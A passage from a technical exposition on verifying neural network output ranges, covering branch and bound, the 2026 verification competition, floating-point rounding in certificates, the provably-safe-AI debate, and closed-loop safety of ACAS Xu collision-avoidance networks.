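A solver could maximise the output directly, subject to all these constraints, but this can be slow. In 2017, Dutta and colleagues described a tool called Sherlock that alternates between a fast local search and a slower solver step. It takes a ReLU network, a set of inputs bounded by linear inequalities and a tolerance δ. The local search starts from some input and looks for higher outputs. All inputs that switch on the same neurons form a region on which the network is linear, so a linear program can find the highest output there. The search then moves to another region and repeats until the output stops improving. Next, the solver looks for any input whose output exceeds the current best by at least δ. If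 there is one, the local search resumes from it. If there is none, the current best plus δ is an upper bound that exceeds the true maximum by at most δ. A corresponding search finds the minimum.

The proof that this loop ends relies on compactness, which guarantees a finite maximum. Each round raises the best value by at least δ, so the number of rounds is limited. For the gauge's score, a search that starts at 0 with δ = 0.1 needs at most 39 rounds to reach 3.89. But compactness doesn't limit the solver's work in each round, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Sherlock scaled consistently to random networks of 250 neurons with sparse connections and 100 with dense ones, and Dutta and colleagues also applied it to networks of up to 1,500 neurons.

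### Branch and bound

The strongest current tools combine fast bounds with exact search. *Branch and bound* takes a network, an input set and a specification, such as "g(x) is at most 0.6", and returns a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, neither. It first uses a relaxation to bound the output. If the bound satisfies the specification, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool splits the problem in two and bounds each part. It discards proved parts and keeps splitting the rest, while also searching for an input that violates the specification.

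For g, the relaxation's upper bound of ¾ is too high to prove the specification. Splitting the input range at x = 0 fixes whether the second neuron is on or off in each half. On the left it is off, and the upper line for the first neuron gives ½(x + 1), which is at most ½. On the right both neurons are on, and g(x) = ½ − x, which is also at most ½. Together, these bounds prove the specification, and ½ is the exact maximum because g(0) = ½. If the specification had been "at most 0.4", a search would have found the counterexample x = 0.

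The method is sound at every stage because the parts together always cover the whole input set. For ReLU networks it is also *complete*, meaning that with enough time it will prove or disprove every specification of this kind. This is because the network is linear on a part once the mode of every neuron is fixed, so a linear program can check that part exactly.

Tools can split either the inputs or the modes of neurons. Cutting each of the gauge's three inputs into 100 parts gives a million boxes, which is manageable. A small colour image has 3,072 inputs, and halving each one once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number with 925 digits. PyRAT, a tool from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks. Splitting on k undecided neurons can still create up to 2ᵏ parts, so the computing time depends largely on how early good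 bounds can discard them.

NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, applies several methods in order of how much computation they need. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first runs simulations to look for a counterexample, then tries a loose outer bound, then a tighter one, and finally an exact computation.

### Why exact ranges are hard to compute

Faster solvers can now handle more cases, but some will probably remain hard because, as Dutta and colleagues note, proving even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

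A logic puzzle makes the connection concrete. Suppose there are m clauses, such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to make as many of them true as possible. Give each statement an input between 0 and 1. ReLU neurons can compute the value of this clause,

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))),

which is 1 if at least one of its parts is true and 0 if none is. They can also compute p − ReLU(2p − 1), the distance from p to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let the network add up all the clause values and subtract m times all these distances.

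Rounding an input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, because moving the input by d lowers each of the m clauses by at most d and shrinks the penalty by m·d. The network's highest output is therefore the largest number of clauses that can be true together. A fast method for computing the output range of every ReLU network would also solve all such puzzles quickly. Allowing an upper bound that is less than 1 too high doesn't make the problem easier, because the maximum is a whole number and rounding the bound down gives it.

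The result concerns the worst case over all networks, and the output range of a particular trained network may be much easier to compute. Assuming NP-complete problems cannot be solved quickly, the result rules out only methods that are both exact and fast for every network.

### Bounds on the whole output distribution

A range gives the possible outputs but not how often each occurs. The gauge's highest reading might be the same whether it reads above 0.95 on half of all trips or on one in a million. Kofnov and colleagues bound these frequencies with two curves, one above and one below the true distribution. Their method takes a trained network and a probability density for the network's inputs on a bounded box.

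The method first uses interval propagation to compute an interval for each neuron and a box that contains the network's output range. It then encloses each curved activation, such as a sigmoid, between two piecewise linear functions. This produces two ReLU networks, one whose output is never below the original's and one whose output is never above it. Both networks are piecewise linear, so if the input density is piecewise polynomial, the probability that each network's output is at most y is a sum of integrals of polynomials over simple shapes. A computer can evaluate these integrals exactly. For other densities, the method bounds the density above and below with polynomials.

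The curves are sound for the density the analyst supplied, and they converge to the true distribution as the approximation gets finer. For a ReLU network with a piecewise polynomial density, they are exact without any refinement.

Kofnov and colleagues tested the method on three small, standard datasets: Iris (flower measurements), Wine and Diabetes. In one Iris example, a network with three layers and 12 neurons classified flowers from two of the four measurements, and the computed distribution matched simulation almost perfectly. In tests with Gaussian inputs and mixtures of Gaussians, a competing method and even simulations with many samples gave estimates that fell outside the guaranteed bounds at some points, where they must be wrong.

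The amount of computation grows steeply because the number of linear pieces can grow like the width of the widest layer raised to the product of the number of inputs and the number of layers. For a width of 12, three layers and two inputs, this is about 3 million, and with four inputs it is about 9 trillion. This growth is consistent with the restriction to small networks in TU Wien's announcement.

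### What the tools could handle in 2026

The yearly verification competition is the best public test of these methods. In July 2026, thirteen tools competed on 553 networks and 3,618 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues awarded 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and deducted 150 for a wrong answer. α,β-CROWN won, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

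Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the techniques above, including zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that came ninth, only searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN with fixed and optimised slopes, without any splitting.

The networks in the competition varied greatly in size:

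| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Input dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 |
| ACAS Xu | avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | classifying images with a transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |
| TinyImageNet | classifying images | 3.6 million | 9,408 |
| cGAN | generating images | 500,000–68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | classifying images | 138 million | 150,000 |

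All three leading tools entered every benchmark, including VGGNet16. The table lists the sizes of the networks the organisers set, which may be larger than those each tool can verify, because a tool can enter a benchmark without solving all its instances. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The biggest image generator has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a tool can split the input ranges many times.

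One entrant, SobolBox, which came twelfth, searches for the output range without computing an outer bound. It samples the network at evenly spread inputs, uses local search to push the most extreme outputs further, and reports a specification as proved if the range it has found contains no violation. The true range may be wider and contain a violation that the search missed. SobolBox's developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound".

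Competition networks take inputs of a fixed size, whereas a language model reads texts of varying length. Verifiers usually handle this by treating each step of reading as another layer, so the cost rises with the length of the text. In November 2026, Xie and Alanwar studied when interval propagation can avoid this. They consider *state-space models* such as Mamba, which read one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and update a state of fixed size. In the simplest layers, each number h in the state changes by the rule

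h ← ah + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and both a and u depend on the recent tokens. Suppose a = 0.9 and u can be anything from −1 to 1. If h starts at 0, its interval grows from [−1, 1] to [−1.9, 1.9] and then more and more slowly towards [−10, 10], which it never leaves however long the text is. Each number in the state evolves separately and its multiplier is never negative, so nothing rotates and there is no wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar prove that, given the intervals for a and u at each step, these updates add no further looseness.

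They use this to certify a model's answer about a document preceded by any number of copies of a passage, even if each copy is slightly altered in a different way. The computation required depends on the length of the passage but not on the number of copies. They also derive certificates for every possible context made from a given set of tokens, but in their tests these were informative mainly when the set contained a single token.

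Interval propagation works less well on older recurrent networks. Xie and Alanwar construct a small LSTM in which disturbances die out over time. Its true output range shrinks as the disturbance ε shrinks, yet interval propagation eventually gives a box at least 0.94 wide for every ε above zero. Training can adapt a network to the method, but can also lower its accuracy. On one task, small minGRU models kept nearly all their certificates when repeated passages were added, with over 80 per cent accuracy on unaltered inputs in every training run. Mamba models trained in the same way fell below 78 per cent accuracy in two of three runs.

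### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

Most of these proofs assume that the network computes with real numbers, but the program in the vehicle rounds after nearly every operation. For example, a network might add 16,777,216 to its input, apply a ReLU and then subtract 16,777,216. For inputs from 0.5 to 1, its range in real arithmetic is [0.5, 1]. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart, so the addition rounds back to 16,777,216 and the program always returns 0. A lower bound of 0.5, correctly proved for real arithmetic, therefore doesn't hold for the program.

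Few trained networks contain anything so extreme, but rounding can also break a certificate in ordinary ones. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier by Tobler and colleagues whose code is formally verified, meaning that there is a machine-checked proof that it does what its designers specified. For an image classifier, it compares the score of the winning class with that of each rival. If the difference between the two, the *margin*, has a Lipschitz constant L, then it can't fall to zero within a distance ε of the image as long as

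margin > Lε.

The certifier computes with exact fractions, but it also treats the classifier's arithmetic as exact. Murray searched for pairs of images on either side of the classifier's decision boundary and found counterexamples for all three of Tobler and colleagues' models, which classify handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs. In each counterexample, the certifier guaranteed that every image within ε of the first would get the same answer, but the classifier gave a different answer for the second image, which was within that distance. The distances were too small to matter in practice with 32-bit arithmetic, but some were large enough to matter with the 16-bit formats, which round more coarsely.

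These failures are surprising because a certifier of this kind normally overestimates how sensitive a network is. Near the decision boundary, that overestimate did not make up for rounding errors, though one might expect it to.

Murray's remedy is to include rounding in the proof. In the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, each basic operation returns the true result times (1 + δ), plus a tiny term η for results close to zero, where δ and η have known limits. Adding up these errors layer by layer gives a limit e on how far the computed margin can stray from the real one, provided that no number gets too large for the format. Murray derives a separate test for that condition. In outline, the certificate then needs

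computed margin > Lε + 2e,

with one e for the rounding at the original image and another for the rounding at the altered one. Rounding thus makes the certified distances smaller, but Murray found that certification stayed practical on handwritten digits and small photographs.

Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a system for machine-checked proofs. Claude Code wrote the roughly 9,000 lines of Rocq, and Murray audited them. The certifier is a Python program with no such proof, though part of it compares its results with those of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. The theory covers fully connected ReLU networks but not activations such as the sigmoid, whose computation involves additional rounding. For the fuel gauge, the theory would apply only up to the score z.

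Rounding in the analysis tool is a separate problem. Xie and Alanwar recheck most of their certificates with outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. This protects the bounds from the tool's rounding errors, but the certificates still apply to a network that computes with real numbers.

In the competition, one tool may prove that a specification holds over the reals while another finds a counterexample that exists only because of rounding. Earlier rules could have accepted both answers. Since 2026, Ladner and colleagues run every proposed counterexample through one fixed version of the reference software. The input must satisfy the specification exactly. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that proposed the counterexample still gets its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that proved the opposite. This settles the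 scoring, but the network may still produce a different output in a vehicle that runs different software.

### The dispute over large transformers

*Provably Safe AI* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) proposed projects for making AI provably safe, which led to a discussion of whether these methods for bounding outputs could scale to the largest models. In the comments on the post, Zac Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet that one of the projects would not achieve nontrivial bounds, because GPUs don't always repeat a calculation exactly and floating-point formats vary. Omohundro replied that a proof doesn't have to simulate the hardware. He said it can use intervals guaranteed to contain the actual values and show that these intervals stay out of the unsafe region.

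Another commenter objected that this fails for systems in real use, such as an 8-bit version of Llama 3 405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter language model. For these, the commenter wrote, "interval propagation will blow up massively and result in vacuous bounds". A bound is vacuous if it includes every output the format allows, like the interval from 0 to 1 for a gauge that ends in a sigmoid. The commenter had seen intervals become extremely wide even for tiny models on toy tasks, though rounding wasn't the cause. A useful result for a large model would require assuming that rounding errors are random and don't systematically add up, which is reasonable in practice but gives up the worst-case guarantee.

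Omohundro agreed that simple interval arithmetic can give bounds that are much too wide. In Omohundro's example, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1]. Better methods keep track of the fact that both terms are the same x, and splitting the input range reduces the error further. But Omohundro also suggested that bounding a complex transformer may be the wrong goal. An AI could instead have to produce a program, a control policy or a simple network for the task, along with a proof that this output meets the safety requirements. People would then rely on the simple controller and its proof, and wouldn't need to bound the model that wrote them.

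The commenter answered that tracking every link between quantities takes exponential time. They also said that requiring proven controllers for every potentially dangerous use would be "cripplingly uncompetitive", even after a massive effort to improve verification.

The later evidence on plain intervals mostly favours the commenter. Llama 3 405B has nearly 3,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 competition table, and the image transformers in the ViT benchmark have fewer than 80,000 parameters. Xie and Alanwar show that architecture matters as well as size and text length, since intervals stay tight over texts of any length in some architectures and become useless in others. But their positive results are for small state-space models and don't cover the attention layers of a transformer.

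Omohundro's alternative is less demanding for the verification tools. Collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters are well within the sizes they can handle, and Dutta and colleagues developed Sherlock with controllers in mind, for example to prove that a network never commands a car's throttle beyond its rated limits. AI systems have also become better at the part Omohundro wanted to give them, as Vibecheck and Murray's Rocq proofs show. The commenter's point about competitiveness is harder to answer. A small controller may be good enough to steer an aircraft away from an intruder, but nobody has a comparably simple program that translates English into Hindi as well as a large language model.

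## What a known output range proves, and what it leaves out

An outer bound, however an analyst computes it, proves a requirement when every value in it is acceptable. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, state the problem for a compact set X of inputs and a set S of safe outputs. A network f is safe on X exactly when its output range lies inside S. An outer bound B contains the range, so it is enough to show that

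f(X) ⊆ B ⊆ S.

If the output bound B lies within the safe set S, no input in the domain can give an unsafe output, including inputs nobody has tried. If B extends beyond S, the bound doesn't establish whether an unsafe output is possible.

Some networks are continuous and reversible, with a continuous inverse. Such a network maps the edge of the input set to the edge of the output range, so if the safe set has no holes, the analyst only has to check inputs on the edge. Most networks are not reversible, and for them this check can miss part of the range. For example, the function x² on [−1, 1] equals 1 at both ends, but its range extends down to 0.

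### Requirements on the output alone

Suppose a network sets the rate of an infusion pump, and no patient may ever receive more than 5 millilitres per hour. An outer bound of [0.2, 4.6] on the network's output is enough to prove that it never exceeds this limit. A pump that never delivered anything would also stay within the limit, so the proof doesn't show that patients receive the dose they need.

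A known output range can also prove that a network respects a machine's physical limits. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) gives the example of a car following another at a distance. A network sets the car's acceleration, which must lie between −B, the hardest possible braking, and A, the strongest possible acceleration. If the output range lies inside [−B, A], the network never commands an acceleration the car can't produce.

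A neural network that controls a car's acceleration may cause a crash even if its output is proven to stay within [−B, A], where B is the maximum braking and A the maximum acceleration. Suppose the car is closing on the one in front at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to match the other car's speed. With a gap of 50 metres, an acceleration of zero is safe for now. With a gap of 11 metres, the car must start braking at full strength within a tenth of a second. Zero is within [−B, A] in both cases, but whether it is safe depends on the gap, which is part of the network's input.

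Guarantees about the ranges of separate components can be combined. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) point out in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* that, to show that component f followed by component g sends every input in X into a set Z, it is enough to find a set Y such that f sends X into Y and g sends Y into Z. If the fuel gauge's readings lie in [0.03, 0.98] and a trip computer multiplies them by 600 kilometres, the displayed distance lies between 18 and 588 kilometres. The team that builds the trip computer needs only the interval, not the gauge's weights. As with interval propagation inside a network, the combined bound can be too wide when several components depend on the same quantity.

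Probabilistic guarantees are harder to combine than guarantees that hold for every input. Suppose a function f sends 95 per cent of inputs into a set Y, and a function g sends 95 per cent of Y into a set Z when points are spread evenly over Y. The outputs of f that land in Y may all fall in the 5 per cent that g sends outside Z. In that case, applying f and then g misses Z for at least 95 per cent of inputs. Mirman and colleagues therefore pass sets of probability distributions from layer to layer instead of single probabilities.

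### Two networks with the same range

Let the input be a number x between 0 and 1, and let the correct output be x itself. Compare two networks:

f(x) = x and g(x) = 1 − x.

Suppose the correct output for each input x in [0, 1] is x itself, and compare a network that computes x with one that computes 1 − x. Both have the output range [0, 1]. The first is always correct, while the second has an error of |1 − 2x|, which is zero only at x = 0.5 and reaches 1 at both ends of the domain. No calculation based only on the output range can distinguish the two networks, even if the range is exact.

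The two networks have the same Lipschitz constant, as do the fuel gauge and its reversed copy, so the constant doesn't help tell them apart either. A narrower range doesn't indicate a more accurate network. A network that always returns 0.5 has a range of a single point, the smallest possible, but is wrong for every input except one. With evenly spread inputs, its average error is 0.25, which is half that of g, while f has an error of zero.

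A network's full behaviour is the set of all pairs (x, f(x)), but its output range contains only the values f(x), without the inputs that produced them. The range is therefore enough to show that a network never recommends a dose above a cap that applies to every patient, but not that it recommends the right dose for each patient. The range does limit the size of the network's errors. If its outputs and the correct answers all lie in [0, 1], no error can exceed 1, and this limit is useful in combination with random tests.

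### Splitting the domain

An analyst can learn much about which inputs produce which outputs by dividing the input domain into cells and computing an output range for each. If the outputs in a cell lie in [l, u] and the correct values lie in [a, b], the error at any input in that cell is at most the larger of u − a and b − l. If the intervals don't overlap, the error is also at least the gap between them.

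With ten cells of width 0.1, three of them look like this:

| Inputs, and correct values | Outputs of f | Error of f | Outputs of g | Error of g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.1] | at most 0.1 | [0.9, 1] | 0.8 to 1 |
| [0.5, 0.6] | [0.5, 0.6] | at most 0.1 | [0.4, 0.5] | 0 to 0.2 |
| [0.9, 1] | [0.9, 1] | at most 0.1 | [0, 0.1] | 0.8 to 1 |

The other cells give the same bound for f, so ten ranges certify that f is never wrong by more than 0.1. The first row alone proves that g is badly wrong. The true error of f is 0, but the ranges can't certify this because they don't show which input produces which output within each cell. Using a hundred cells would reduce the bound to 0.01.

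If the analyst has a formula for the correct value, they can skip the cells and bound the error directly by treating it as the output of a larger network. Over the whole domain, the error f(x) − x has range {0} and the error g(x) − x has range [−1, 1].

Either way, the column of outputs comes from the network's weights, but the column of correct values has to come from somewhere else. The correct values are trivial in this example, but for most tasks that people give to neural networks, nobody has them for every cell.

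Aircraft collision avoidance is a rare case in which engineers do have something close to a complete answer key. ACAS Xu is a system under development that tells a drone which way to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its designers computed a score for each possible piece of advice in each situation and stored the scores in a table, which is too big for the computers on many aircraft. Neural networks can compress it. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, describe how to do this without introducing errors. An earlier version of their method worked as follows:

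1. Divide the possible situations into boxes along the grid lines of the table, 304,000 boxes in a restricted version of the problem.
2. For each box, use a verification tool to find all the advice the network could give there, and compare it with the table's.
3. Store the table's entries for every box where the tool can't confirm agreement.
4. In flight, look up the current situation among the stored boxes first, and use the network only if it isn't there.

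Christensen and colleagues use simplified open-source versions of the system, run the network on every point of a finer grid, and store the points where it is wrong. The best networks matched the table on at least 97 per cent of the data, and storing the network and its exceptions instead of the full table reduced the space needed by a factor of up to almost a thousand. This method checks the grid points but not the situations between them, whereas the earlier version covered whole boxes.

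In both versions, "correct" means "the same as the table", but the table could also be wrong. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier work had found that the original proposal for ACAS X, the family of systems that includes ACAS Xu, was unsafe.

### Margins between classes

A classifier returns the class with the highest score, but knowing the range of each score is often not enough to tell which class that is. For example, if two classes have scores s₁(x) = x + 1 and s₂(x) = x, for x from 0 to 10, their ranges are [1, 11] and [0, 10]. These overlap almost entirely, but the classifier returns the first class for every input because s₁ − s₂ is always 1.

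The remedy is to compute the range of the difference, or margin, instead of the ranges of the scores. Class t wins throughout a region if, for every other class j,

s_t(x) − s_j(x) > 0 for all x in the region.

An extra layer that subtracts the scores turns this into an ordinary question about an output range, with the positive numbers as the safe set.

The method of Mirman and colleagues also handles regions where the highest-scoring class varies. In their worked example, a box that holds 60 per cent of the probability lies entirely where the first class scores higher. The remaining 40 per cent lies along a line segment that includes a point with scores of 2.75 and 3, where the second class scores higher. The first class therefore wins with a probability of at least 0.6. They applied the method to a classifier that decides whether a person in a picture is bald, and checked its answer as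 the head turns. A second network generates these pictures, so the guarantee covers the generated pictures and extends to photographs only as far as the photographs resemble them.

A positive margin over a region shows that the classifier gives the same answer throughout it, but not that the answer is right. If the classifier mistakes a red traffic light for a green one with a wide margin, the certificate shows only that it answers "green" for every input in the region. To show that the answer is right, someone has to know the right class for at least one input in the region and know that all the others share it.

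### Clipping

Engineers can impose a bound instead of proving one. *Clipping* to an interval [l, u] replaces any output below l with l and any output above u with u, and leaves other outputs unchanged. Like the sigmoid at the end of the fuel gauge, clipping bounds the output range whatever the weights are.

Clipping is good engineering for a hard limit such as the dose cap. It can also reduce errors. If the correct value lies in [l, u], moving an outside value to the nearest end always brings it closer to the correct one. But clipping doesn't change values that are already inside the range. The outputs of g are already in [0, 1], so clipping them to that range doesn't correct any of its errors.

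Clipping can also hide a fault. Suppose the right rate for a patient is 0.5 millilitres per hour and the network outputs 50. Clipping reduces this to 5, which is within the cap but still ten times too high. A nurse would have noticed a rate of 50, but 5 looks ordinary. A system that clips should therefore record how often it does so.

A limit that depends on the input is more useful for safety than a fixed interval. In the car example, a *runtime monitor* can check each proposed acceleration against the current gap and speed, and brake if the proposal isn't safe in that situation. Teuber and colleagues build on a tool that derives such a monitor from a proof about the car's motion. The monitor works because its safe set contains pairs of situations and actions, whereas a fixed interval doesn't record which action goes with which situation.

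### From the network to the aircraft

The collision-avoidance networks are the best-studied example of the gap between proving something about a network and making a claim about a system. The proposed design for ACAS Xu replaces a table of over 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks totaling about 3 megabytes. Each network receives the intruder's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one each for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. The system selects one of the 45 networks based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude.

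Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks in *Reluplex*. The first, a plain question about an output range, caps the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and slow. Proving it for 41 networks took about four and a half days of computing, and the solver timed out on the other four. The third and fourth are margin questions, which require that "clear of conflict" never have the lowest score when the intruder is directly ahead. Both held for all 42 networks tested.

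The second property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is far away, was false for 35 networks. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so the specification was at fault. The eighth property exposed an input on which a network disagreed with the table, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

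These ten properties are still a standard benchmark. Ladner and colleagues included them in the 2026 competition, as 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each. But each property concerns only one of the many decisions in a flight. When the aircraft turns in response to the network's advice, the next input changes, and so does the next advice. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) call properties of the networks alone "sanity checks" that don't guarantee safety over time.

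Their alternative is a *closed-loop* analysis, which includes the motion of the aircraft. It divides all possible encounters into cells and uses a verification tool to list the advice the networks could give in each. It then applies the laws of motion to compute every cell the aircraft could be in one second later, and repeats this until the set of reachable cells stops changing. If no cell in that final set is a near mid-air collision (aircraft within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically), none can happen under the assumptions made.

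Julian and Kochenderfer applied this to two simplified systems of their own, one that advises climbing or descending and one that advises turning. The turning system needed 74 million cells and 227 hours of processor time. Both systems proved safe, but the proofs depended heavily on assumptions about the people and equipment around the network:

- The vertical system remained safe if the aircraft's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but not provably so at 6.
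- With a pilot who reacts up to three seconds late, the analysis could no longer exclude collisions, because the networks kept reversing their advice. A rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.
- With errors of up to 5 per cent in the measured position of the intruder, the turning system could not be proved safe.

Such a failed proof isn't evidence of a real danger, since the method overestimates what can happen. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) reported a more worrying result. Bak and Tran studied the 45 networks themselves under ideal conditions, with perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice and an intruder that flies straight ahead at constant speed. They worked backwards from all possible near mid-air collisions. At each step, they computed which situations one second earlier could have led there and kept those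 in which the networks would have given the advice that leads there. They stopped when no situations remained or when they reached one where the encounter had not yet begun. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks.

The search usually found a collision within a minute, and the same encounters also ended in collisions without the rounding. In one, a faster aircraft approaches from behind, and the drone is already moving out of its path when the system turns it back into that path. In another, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn seconds before the collision, when the measured angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran suspect this jump in the input is the cause.

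None of this contradicts the properties proved in *Reluplex*. A network can advise a turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead, as the third property requires, and still advise the wrong sequence of turns over the next minute. The set of possible outputs was already known, since it consists of five pieces of advice.

The collisions are also consistent with the earlier proof, in which Julian and Kochenderfer fixed the drone's speed at 200 feet per second and the intruder's at 185. At those speeds, Bak and Tran also proved the rounded version of the original system safe, in about a minute. The collisions appeared when they let the speeds vary over the system's design range. They proved the rounded system safe for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but found a collision at 964. Both of Bak and Tran's proofs apply to the system with rounding, so an operator who wants to rely on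 them has to build the rounding in.

Closed-loop safety can sometimes be reduced to the right property of the network. Teuber and colleagues start from a *control envelope*, a rule for which actions are allowed in each situation, and a proof that any controller that follows the rule stays safe forever. They then check whether the network follows it in every situation the proof covers. If it does, the network is safe for an unlimited time, and the analyst doesn't have to simulate any motion. The argument again relies on containment in a safe set, but this set consists of pairs of situations and actions.

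One study tested eight networks that advise climbing or descending, one for each possible previous piece of advice, against an intruder in level flight. It found two safe and six unsafe. In one unsafe case, the aircraft has been told to climb, the network then advises a steep descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. When intruders could climb or descend, a partial search found failures in the other two networks.

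### From the network to the message

When a network is part of a larger AI system, its output often reaches people as a statement, such as "your form is complete". In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Alglave and Cousot (2026) argue that verified properties of the network do not establish that such a statement is reliable. They call an individual claim reliable when the available evidence supports it, and do not use the word to mean a probability of correct operation.

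Their example is an AI agent that helps a woman called Oma renew her passport. The agent checks that her draft application is ready and stores the result, "passed", in its memory. Oma then edits a required field. The stored result is still true of the old draft, but it no longer justifies submitting the new one, even if the network that produced it met its specification.

Alglave and Cousot count a claim as reliable only if the message asserts it, accepted knowledge of the subject and the system's sources both justify it, and nothing in the agent's current context contradicts the message. Before the agent may act on the claim, the evidence must also be up to date and the agent must have permission. Almost all of these conditions concern things outside the network, such as the current draft, the passport rules and Oma's consent, and can't be established from an output range or any other property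 of the function from inputs to outputs.

Information can also disappear before it reaches the network. Suppose the system stores every passport scan as a small thumbnail, and a sharp scan and a blurred one produce the same thumbnail. The network receives identical inputs, so its output can't depend on whether the passport number was legible. Splitting the domain doesn't help, because both scans map to the same point.

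This argument rests on definitions and a small worked example, not on measurements of how often real agents fail this way. The draft, the rules and the time could be added to the specification, but the proof would then have to cover the whole system and its surroundings, and someone would have to supply the rules and the interpretation of each message. Alglave and Cousot leave both to the people who build the application.

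They offer a guard that checks each action before the system carries it out. The guard allows an action only if it would be acceptable in every state of the world that fits what the system has observed. The logic is the same as for the dose cap, with possible states of the world in place of possible outputs. The weakness is also the same, since a guard that blocks everything is sound too. For example, if a thumbnail could have come from either scan, and only the sharp one is acceptable, the guard has to reject both.

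## From finitely many tests to a guarantee for every input

An engineer can test a network on only finitely many inputs, but the fuel gauge's operating domain contains infinitely many combinations of voltage, tilt and temperature. Christensen and colleagues faced the same problem with their collision-avoidance networks, which they ran at every point of a grid but not between the points. Finitely many tests can also bound the output between test points if the domain is compact and the engineer knows how fast the output can change.

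### A finite cover of the domain

Suppose an engineer chooses a tolerance ε, say 0.1 for the gauge. Because the gauge is continuous, every input c has an open ball around it in which the reading stays within ε of f(c). These balls cover the operating domain, and since the domain is compact, finitely many of them, centred on inputs c₁, …, c_N, are enough to cover it. If the engineer tests the gauge at these N centres and knows the size of each ball, she knows every reading in the domain to within 0.1.

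Ganev, van Laarhoven and Walters (2021), in *Universal approximation and model compression for radial neural networks*, use such a cover to build a network that approximates a given function, with one layer for each ball. They know this function, so they can choose the balls to suit it. A tester can't, because the size of each ball depends on how the gauge behaves between the test points, which is what the tester wants to find out.

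Suppose a component must always return less than 0.1 for inputs from 0 to 1. Engineers test it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and it returns exactly 0 all 101 times. The component could still be this network of three ReLU neurons:

s(x) = 250[ReLU(x − 0.501) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.505) + ReLU(x − 0.509)].

Its output is 0 up to x = 0.501, rises to 1 at 0.505 and returns to 0 at 0.509. The whole spike fits between the tests at 0.50 and 0.51. Tests spaced 0.001 apart would detect it, but a narrower spike could fit between those.

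The function s does have a finite cover. One of the balls must contain the peak, so the output at that ball's centre must be above 0.9, which puts the centre within 0.0004 of 0.505. Only someone who already knew about the spike would think of testing there. Every continuous function has a finite set of tests that is enough, but the set depends on the function, and no single finite set works for all of them.

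A bound on the slope limits how high the output can spike between tests. If the Lipschitz constant is at most L, and the output is 0 at two tests 0.01 apart, then the output between them is at most 0.005L. With L = 10 that is 0.05, so the 101 tests and the bound together prove that the component meets its specification. A spike of height 1 between two tests would require a Lipschitz constant of at least 200.

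### How many tests it takes

With a known L, every ball can have the same radius, ε/L, so the engineer can count the tests before running any. For example, if L = 10 and the tolerance ε is 0.1, the radius is 0.01. If the distance between two inputs is their largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm), each ball is a cube 0.02 wide. When the inputs fill [0, 1]^d, 50 cubes fit along each axis, so covering the domain takes 50^d tests.

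| Inputs (d) | Tests | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | about a ten-thousandth of a second |
| 6 | 16 billion | 16 seconds |
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ | 3 years |
| 784 | about 10¹³³² | about 10¹³¹⁵ years |

The gauge has three inputs. A greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, has 784.

Placing the tests more cleverly doesn't help. Each cube has a volume of 0.02^d, so fewer than 50^d cubes leave some input uncovered. The function that returns 10 times the distance from its input to the nearest test point has a Lipschitz constant of 10 and returns 0 in every test, but its output at the uncovered input is above 0.1. A tester who knows only L and the test results can't exclude this function. Methods that also use the weights in other ways, such as branch and bound, may need far fewer evaluations.

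The count also depends on how one measures distance. For ordinary Euclidean distance, Ganev and colleagues give an upper limit of ⌈L√d/(2ε)⌉^d balls, where the brackets mean rounding up. With the same L and ε, this is 87³ = 658,503 for three inputs. It is higher because changing all three inputs by 0.01 is a Euclidean distance of about 0.017, so L = 10 allows the output to change more.

### Zakrzewski's fuel gauge

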